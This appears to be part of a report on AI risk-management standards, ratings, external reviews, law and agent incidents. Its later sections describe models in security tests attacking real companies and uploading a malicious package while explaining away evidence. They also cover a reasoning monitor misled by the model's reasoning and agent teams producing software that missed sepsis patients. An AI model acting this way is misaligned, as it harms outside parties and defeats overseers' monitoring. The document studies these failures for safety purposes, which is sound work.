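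The best argument that ISO 31000 can handle the combined risk from all developers is that it applies to any organisation, including a regulator. A public body trying to limit the total number of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals could follow the standard's ordinary cycle by setting a national limit, collecting estimates from every developer, adding them up and acting if the total was too high. But ISO can't create that body or give it legal powers. The regulator would also need all developers to measure risk from the same baseline, which they don't currently do in their safety policies.

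## How organisations use the standards

Outside checks on frontier AI apply to one company at a time, because no public body adds up the risk from every frontier model. Auditors certify a company's procedures, non-profits rate its published plans, and independent evaluators review its risk assessments. Rules in the European Union and California now require some of this documentation. Companies have used similar checks in workplace safety for decades, and researchers have measured whether the checks prevent harm.

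### Certificates and workplace injuries

OHSAS 18001 was a standard for managing occupational health and safety, and became the basis for the newer ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, both describe procedures an organisation should have, such as looking for hazards, training staff and investigating accidents. Neither sets a maximum number of injuries, so a certified workplace could still have a poor safety record.

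Early research on such systems was limited. The Institute for Work & Health's *Workplace health and safety management systems show promise* (2007), which summarises a systematic review, reports mostly favourable results. But the studies were few and of moderate quality, so the reviewers did not recommend for or against any system.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) provides better evidence, combining certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data on individual American workplaces. Workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to get certified in the first place. The paper also estimates that certification itself reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24 per cent.

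An example with invented figures shows how Viswanathan and colleagues separated the two effects. Suppose injuries per 100 workers fell from 5 to 3.6 at workplaces that became certified, and from 6 to 5.4 at the average uncertified workplace. Comparing 3.6 with 5.4 would suggest that certification cut injuries by a third. The researchers instead matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. If injuries at the matched workplaces fell from 5 to 4.5, the certified ones would probably have reached 4.5 without certification. Certification then accounts only for the further drop from 4.5 to 3.6, which is 20 per cent.

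Researchers can match workplaces only on characteristics they have data for. If a new manager improved safety and also applied for the certificate, some of the improvement would have happened without the certificate. The firms that apply aren't always the safer ones. In Spain, certificates were more common in industries with worse accident records, and certification was only loosely related to lower accident rates.

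Evidence on ISO 45001 is weaker. *Enhancing OSH Performance* draws on data from 100 organisations and reports fewer injuries and deaths in the certified ones. A survey of 151 people supported the result. But a simple comparison like this can't show whether the standard made organisations safer or whether safer organisations chose to adopt it.

The American study is still reasonable evidence that a standard for procedures can reduce common injuries. This may not carry over to AI catastrophes, partly because they would be much rarer. A factory with 50 injuries a year finds out fairly quickly whether its new procedures work. Suppose that each of ten AI developers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that certification lowers this by a fifth. Over 20 years, the expected number of catastrophes would fall from 0.2 to 0.16. There would most likely be none in either case,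 so no one could learn from the record whether certification had helped.

Rare disasters can also have different causes from everyday injuries. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and an independent panel led by James Baker later found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its refineries were managing the risk of such disasters well. Procedures that prevent slips on stairs do little to stop a tower from overflowing with fuel. Similarly, an AI developer could reduce the number of wrongly deleted files without getting any better at preventing a biological attack.

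Workplace injuries happen on the employer's premises, to people it knows. Many harms from a general-purpose model would instead happen at a customer's business or to members of the public, and the developer might never hear about them.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that its AI management system had received accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance has listed the certificate in its public STAR Registry since October 2025 (*STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC*, 2025). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certificate in November 2024, and its first follow-up audit a year later produced no findings.

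The AWS certificate covers only four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A customer who uses a different Amazon AI service can't rely on it. As in ISO 31000's cycle, someone has to choose the scope before the checking begins.

Anthropic describes its certificate as independent validation that it has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. The software company Anaplan goes further in its promotional material, saying that an audited system "actually proves those commitments". By Anaplan's account, the auditor examines how an organisation develops, deploys and monitors AI in practice. That is more than reading a policy, but it is still a check on procedures, and the auditor doesn't have to work out whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

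Suppose an auditor visits the imaginary company after its committee approved version 7 of a model and the deployment team launched version 8. The auditor asks for evidence that the company tests models before release, and the company produces an accurate evaluation report, the meeting minutes and a signed approval. The company has followed its procedure, and the auditor would notice the problem only by comparing the version in the report with the one in use. The auditor could also miss the problem with the reviewers who approve each payment in two seconds, because the log shows that a person approved every payment.

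An experienced auditor might notice either problem, but an audit mainly checks whether the company follows its procedures. An analyst using STPA asks whether those procedures would keep the system safe if everyone followed them. The analyst's question is the one that matters for emergent hazards, because people can cause them while doing their jobs correctly.

An audit can help with more basic weaknesses, such as the optional ethics reviews and undocumented systems that Rismani, Shelby and colleagues heard about in their interviews. An auditor can ask who is responsible for a review and where the records are. Companies that have to answer these questions every year are more likely to have the documents a hazard analyst needs.

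ISO/IEC 42001 was published only in 2023. Researchers would need years of comparable harm records from certified and uncertified companies to repeat the American injury study for AI. They would also have to decide which company to count a harm against when a developer, a reseller and a customer all contributed to it.

### Ratings of developers' safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated twelve developers' safety frameworks (their public plans for managing catastrophic risks). It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries, in four categories: identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. A score of 0 per cent means that a framework doesn't mention a practice, and 100 per cent means exemplary implementation (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely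 lacking*, 2025).

In the December 2025 version, the frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Nearly all the companies failed to define their risk tolerance in numbers, to specify the capability level at which they would pause development, and to search systematically for unknown risks.

The first gap partly reflects SaferAI's own views. Some of the researchers who rate the companies also build numerical risk models, and they mark companies down for lacking numerical limits that nobody can yet check reliably. The third gap is harder to excuse. A developer that tests only for dangers it has already listed, such as help with biological weapons, has no organised way to discover that its reviewers have stopped reading or that a reseller has removed a filter.

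METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and their risks, found nine elements that recur across companies' policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds, security for the model's files, safeguards on deployment, conditions for halting, and a timetable for evaluations among them. A structured hazard analysis such as STPA or HAZOP isn't one of the nine. The policies differ, and NVIDIA's and Cohere's put more weight on risks in particular fields of use. A developer may also analyse hazards without mentioning it in its framework, as Google's engineers did with STPA for years on internal systems.

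The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, has a wider scope. A panel of experts grades companies on an American school scale from A (4 points) to F (0). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first in the summer 2026 edition with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The scorecard in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) also covers Meta and Alibaba Cloud, as well as xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which each received an F.

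Anthropic got about two-thirds of the available points on this index, while no company got more than 35 per cent from SaferAI. The results are compatible because SaferAI marked documents against established risk management, whereas the index also covers governance, transparency and documented harms. eWeek notes that the grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs.

Both exercises depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company may score badly despite managing risk well in private, or score well for a good framework that it ignores. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual practice. They said companies still lacked basics such as independent oversight, transparent threat modelling, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards.

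### Outside reviews of finished risk assessments

A finished risk assessment is closer to actual practice than a framework, because it contains the company's reasons for believing that particular models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed examples. Its argument about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) rests on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

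The seventh claim, that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, is the most exposed to emergent hazards. If the list omits an important route to disaster, the overall conclusion can be wrong even if the other claims are all correct about the listed routes. Anthropic spends about two pages on this claim and about nine on concealed abilities. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude is its own model and might share some blind spots with the models under assessment.

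METR reviewed sections of Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026.

| Review | Subject | What METR could examine | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Risk from AI automating research | The February report and some non-public material | The risk was very low, but the report didn't establish this |
| October | Risk from misalignment | The internal version of the August report | The risk was probably low |
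| November | Risk from AI automating research | A private version of the August report and extensive internal data | The risk was low, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold |

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that were not in the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

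The reason for a low rating affects how long it stays valid. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is the product of three probabilities: that a model is capable of causing one, that it would try, and that the safeguards would fail. Two companies arrive at the same figure in different ways:

First company: 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005

Second company: 1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005

Two companies can report the same 1 in 2,000 risk of catastrophe for different reasons. The first company's model is probably too weak to cause one, while the second company's model is capable of it but has good safeguards. If the first company then releases a fully capable model and changes nothing else, its risk rises to 1 in 20. The second company's risk stays the same if its safeguards work equally well against newer models. According to METR, Anthropic was closer to the first company's position, so the finding that its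 July models posed a low risk is poor evidence about later models.

The May review shows that a company can reach the right conclusion with a weak argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also said that the argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on the original report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

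METR had much better access by November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On 10 November, in an amended version of an October securities filing, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

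Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. They have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself considered open to several interpretations. Anthropic gave a plausible reason for the redactions, which was that publishing the evidence could accelerate other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole October review, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions.

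One error in the earlier assessment came to light without a reviewer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic revised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Anthropic had held its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for about a year when it published its first risk report in February 2026, so neither the certificate nor the finished assessment guaranteed that the safeguards were working.

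The company might have been able to find this hazard without a systems-based method. An ordinary FMEA worksheet has a place to record how easily the team would detect a failed filter, and a routine test with prohibited requests might have exposed the gap within days. Companies can miss simple failures as well as emergent hazards, even when they write long reports.

Reports like these are still useful, because outsiders can dispute a numbered claim more easily than a general assurance. METR could identify the weak survey only because Anthropic had described it. But *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, but people can easily disagree about what wording such as "somewhat unlikely" means. Cotra adds that no settled way exists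 to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and that good results on alignment tests may only show that the model learned in training to game them. An auditor can check whether a company ran such a test, but that doesn't establish what the result means.

### Legal duties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a provider writes a framework, identifies and analyses systemic risks, decides whether they are acceptable, applies safeguards, and reports on the model to the EU's AI Office. It must also track and report serious incidents. The steps resemble ISO's cycle, but they concern harm to the public and society instead of the provider's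 own objectives.

The Code requires every provider to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also use a structured process to look for other systemic risks. This addresses the gap SaferAI found in the search for unknown risks, although the Code, like ISO 31000, doesn't require a particular method such as STPA.

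California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. DLA Piper (2025) explains that large frontier developers must write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also describe their approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". According to National Law Review, these duties are now in effect, and every frontier developer, large or small, must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

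SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and requires only an explanation, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis from July 2025, when the bill was still before the legislature. A developer that cites ISO 31000 and explains how it uses the standard may therefore meet this part of the law without having chosen a suitable way to find hazards. JD Supra's compliance guide, *California SB 53*, lists incorporating standards as a core element of the framework, which sounds as though a developer must adopt them.

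SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and that involves particular conduct by a model, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon or evading its developer's control. The forty companies that each make online information slightly less reliable would not cause such an incident. Pharmacists who gradually lose the ability to check doses by hand would not cause one either, at least until a faulty model injured enough people at once, and even then the model's conduct might not qualify.

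The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq. The duties for large developers apply above $500 million in annual revenue, according to Secure Privacy, so the penalty for one violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue. Bad publicity or losing a large customer could cost much more.

Neither the Attorney General nor the European Commission appears to have published findings on how well developers comply. The closest substitute is a December 2025 review for the Future of Life Institute, in which an independent panel judged that companies' safety practices fell below emerging standards such as the EU's Code. Unlike a regulator, the panel had no power to demand internal records.

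Making commitments legally binding may also encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called this second document weaker and said it had no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Companies do need to change their procedures as they learn about new hazards, but if the binding document omits internal use, a regulator enforcing it would have little power over internal coding agents like those Carlucci and colleagues studied.

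## Incidents and experiments with AI agents

NASA, Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank all employed people to manage risk, and each still had a disaster. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, use these and other cases to argue that AI developers are ignoring what safety researchers already know. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model classifies things.)

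### Lessons from earlier disasters

Kroll and colleagues conclude that organisations misjudge risks, reward growth over safety, constantly rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and blame operators for accidents. Boeing, for example, told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was already proven in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

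At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. It responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

The bank's staff had already found the hazard, so a better method of finding hazards wouldn't have saved the bank. Such a method might have helped at Chernobyl. Kroll and colleagues attribute that accident to interactions between components that were working as designed. The paper fairly describes both cases as failures to manage a whole system, but they need different remedies. STPA and the network methods help people find hazards, but they do little for an organisation that ignores its own findings.

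Kroll and colleagues also claim that "few if any" approaches to risk management in computing are known to find system-level problems, whether inside an AI system or between the system and its surroundings. The disasters are weak evidence for this because most happened outside computing, and the paper doesn't test or systematically review the approaches that computing companies use. The organisations were all chosen because something went wrong, so to learn whether a permanent rush causes disasters, researchers would also have to study organisations that rushed and had none.

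Google's use of STPA seems to be a limited counterexample. In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), workshop participants drew a control structure for how Google's engineers respond to software outages. Kroll and colleagues themselves praise site reliability engineering, the discipline those engineers practise, for combining technical measures with a culture that lets people delay a launch. But outages are frequent, easy to see and expensive for the company, unlike many harms from AI. The claim is easier to defend if it means that nobody has shown how well any approach finds such problems, and the few controlled tests of hazard analysis support that reading.

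### Security tests that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched records of 141,006 of its own security-test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. A search of about 481 million records found no other incidents as serious.

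In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Four things combined:

- **Configuration:** the environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither knew.
- **Instructions:** the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but didn't tell it which systems it could attack.
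- **Model:** the models explained away signs that they had reached real systems, or recognised a real target and assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- **Monitoring:** Anthropic generally checked only a sample of test records, after the tests had finished.

The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions, because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded the target was real.

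In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. After learning more, it retreated from this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September. The company said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blamed biased reasoning, which favoured whatever let the model continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

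Researchers reached this view partly by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real hardly changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. These rates are hard to apply to the real internet because a model that believed it was in a simulation during this test was correct.

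Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a sealed environment. The open connection wasn't an emergent hazard in the strict sense, because someone could have discovered it by examining the network alone. The effect of the prompt was emergent, because "you have no internet access" is true and harmless in a sealed environment but gives the model a reason to treat a real company as fictional in an open one.

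### Two analyses in hindsight

Anyone who knows how these incidents ended can write a convincing analysis of them. The two analyses below are both hindsight, so they illustrate the methods without testing them. An ordinary risk register might have contained these invented entries:

| Risk (hindsight) | Likelihood | Severity | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody leaves a test environment connected to the internet | Low | Low | The targets are fictional |
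| A model attacks a system outside the test | Low | High | The environment is sealed |

Each entry looks acceptable because it relies on the other. The low severity in the top row depends on the model attacking only fictional targets, and the control in the bottom row depends on nobody having left a connection open. Anthropic acknowledges that a test with only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk. A careful team could still have prevented the incidents with this register by giving the open connection a high severity and checking the network before every test.

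An analyst using STPA might start from the loss "damage to outside organisations" and the hazard "a model that has been told to attack can reach real systems". The next table lists some unsafe control actions and their causes.

| Controller | Unsafe control action (hindsight) | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular | They start a test in a connected environment | Both believe it is sealed, and no check would correct them |
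| Anthropic's evaluation staff | They don't stop a run that has reached a real system | They receive no warning during the run |
| The model | It attacks a real system | The prompt gives it a false picture of its surroundings, and it discounts evidence to the contrary |

The bottom row is the most useful addition because it treats the model as a controller with its own process model, partly supplied by the prompt, so the prompt's wording becomes something to fix. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the environment and gives the model internet access, which would make the old wording false.

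Anthropic also asks partners to verify the isolation before each evaluation, state which targets are in scope, confirm that the task has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen. The company does not describe doing an STPA, though one could easily have led to the same list.

STPA would also prompt an analyst to examine the new monitors. Anthropic tested one type, which reads the model's reasoning after a run, on the original incidents. It would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that the environment was simulated. An analyst might predict this by asking where the monitor gets its feedback. An analyst would have been much less likely to predict from a control diagram how persistently Mythos 5 would dismiss the evidence, which Anthropic learned only by experiment.

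### What would count as foresight

Nobody appears to have published an STPA or FRAM analysis of these incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reports an attempt to recreate the start of the Hugging Face incident, but it isn't an STPA. METR has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents with access to records and staff, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's report for their October review.

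Carlucci and colleagues came closest to predicting the incidents in their study of a typical developer's coding agent, published in June, before the disclosures. One hazard they identified is that "safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level" of a model. This fits the incidents, but it would fit almost any accident involving a capable model. They also drew the system boundary around the developer's own organisation, which excludes an outside firm's test environment. Anthropic made a similar omission in the company-wide security programme it began in April. It later concluded that the programme had missed evaluations, above all those run by third parties.

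Analysts should see only the prompts, contracts and network plans from before an incident, just as they would see only earlier documents in a test on past releases. Some cases should come from tests in which nothing went wrong, so that a team that predicts trouble everywhere scores poorly. Each team should submit the same number of hazards, perhaps its top ten, because otherwise the method with the longest list has an advantage.

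The judges would have to decide beforehand how specific a prediction must be, because this greatly affects how many incidents count as predicted. "The model misbehaves" is too vague to count, but "the environment is connected, nobody checks, and the prompt tells the model that everything it finds is simulated" should count. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures, treats an incident as covered if the company disclosed that type of risk, and notes that matching the text more closely would give a lower count.

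Most analysts now know too much about the Anthropic incidents to assess them without hindsight. A better test would have teams submit their lists before a developer's next round of evaluations, then compare the lists with what happens. Collecting enough incidents might take years, although including near misses would shorten the wait.

### Teams of agents and diffused responsibility

Each of Anthropic's incidents involved one copy of a model working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when several copies share a job. In the main experiment, agents wrote software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

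They gave the agents two goals that no software could meet together: to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases, and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people. The lowest possible average was therefore:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

Teams usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict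 how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from results on one other task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. Across all five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The difference fell to 4 points when the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed the problem and tried to fix it, so these behaviours account for about 84 per cent of the original difference.

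This is good evidence of a link but does not prove causation, because the researchers didn't control which runs included a test or a fix. The language model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's outcome. The link was weaker in the news task, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The remedies are easier to interpret because the researchers assigned them. Group chats and reviews of one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible didn't reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. In STPA's terms, the lead fills a gap in the control structure, because no member of the original team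 was responsible for keeping the combined software safe.

All the models were Anthropic's. The sepsis score counts only the cases caught, so software that treated every patient would get a perfect score. Some of the improvement may reflect more cautious software. For example, the specification hardly changed how often agents tested their work, and seems to have helped by making each part more conservative.

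### One shared agent or one for each user

Agents can also interfere with one another when they serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The study used up to five models from three companies and 77 scenarios in four settings, each with too little of something to satisfy everyone. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three settings. The scores for the computing budget and the release queue are shares of the best achievable result. The clinic score is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time while the patient they displaced was rebooked.

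| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could message one another | A remedy that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead that ranks jobs by value |
| Queue for releasing software | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | Stricter instructions about booking |

No agent took charge of the shared computing budget, and this resembles, on a small scale, the hazards that no organisation is responsible for. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent.

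In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, the request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases it hadn't arrived when that agent ordered. An analyst using Net-HARMS could have predicted this with the risk mode "communication mistimed".

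The clinic's failures are harder to explain with methods that look for missing information. In 80 per cent of the cases where the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls and Opus 5's team failed to book the patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Across both kinds of scenario, Opus 5's agents succeeded in 81 per cent of episodes when they couldn't message one another and 70 per cent of the same episodes when they could. An analyst who considered only broken links in the network would have expected them to do worse without messages.

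The remedies didn't transfer well between settings. A lead improved the use of the computing budget, but giving one agent sole control of group orders worked no better than rerunning the failed attempts. When orders were blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed attempts succeeded, compared with 46 per cent in a plain rerun.

The single agent had the advantage of receiving everybody's requests directly. Real systems may lack this advantage, because rival companies or strangers booking at the same clinic may not want to share an agent. Paliskara and colleagues also designed the scenarios to create conflict, so the results don't show how often such problems occur in ordinary use.

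Both research teams found these hazards by running the system, without a formal hazard analysis. A company can repeat a release meeting 30 times with agents that have no memory of the previous attempts, which it can't do with human staff. This makes experiments a promising but expensive way to find emergent hazards. Running 74 of the scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). Experiments also cover only the situations somebody thinks to set up. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

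### What incident databases leave out

Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a count of incidents depends on how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. If reports rise from 100 to 180 in a year while use doubles, harm per use has fallen by 10 per cent, provided that journalists still cover the same share of cases. If that share has halved, harm per use has risen by 80 per cent.

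A single database entry can also represent one person or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched a database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 entries for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

Incident records are especially likely to miss slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on AI or subtle persuasion rarely produces a single event to report. The study also records only one main failure per incident, which hides how failures combined. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that journalists tend not to cover technical incidents in which nobody dies.

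The Anthropic incidents could easily have stayed out of the databases. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations affected in the cases disclosed in July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The public learned of the incidents because OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records and publish what it found. In the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the access to misconfigured test environments. The entry dates from 1 September, eight days before Anthropic published its revised account. Someone counting causes from that entry would record the misconfiguration but miss the roles of the instructions, the monitoring and the models' biased reasoning.

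Mandatory reporting would fill only some of these gaps. Mengesha and colleagues point out that companies in the European Union report serious incidents to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish the reports. California's law covers only a few developers and the most serious events, and it doesn't require public disclosure either.

Incident reporting can't provide data on events that haven't happened. Kroll and colleagues observe that harm proves a system was unsafe, but a system can be unsafe without having caused any. Suppose a developer has released 20 models without a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 14 per cent chance of one, the developer would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of a clean record (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so that record can't rule out a risk that almost anyone would consider intolerable.

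When Anthropic checked its own test environments in August, it found several misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system. A developer that records such near misses can learn about a hazard before anyone is harmed, but a database built from news reports will rarely contain them.
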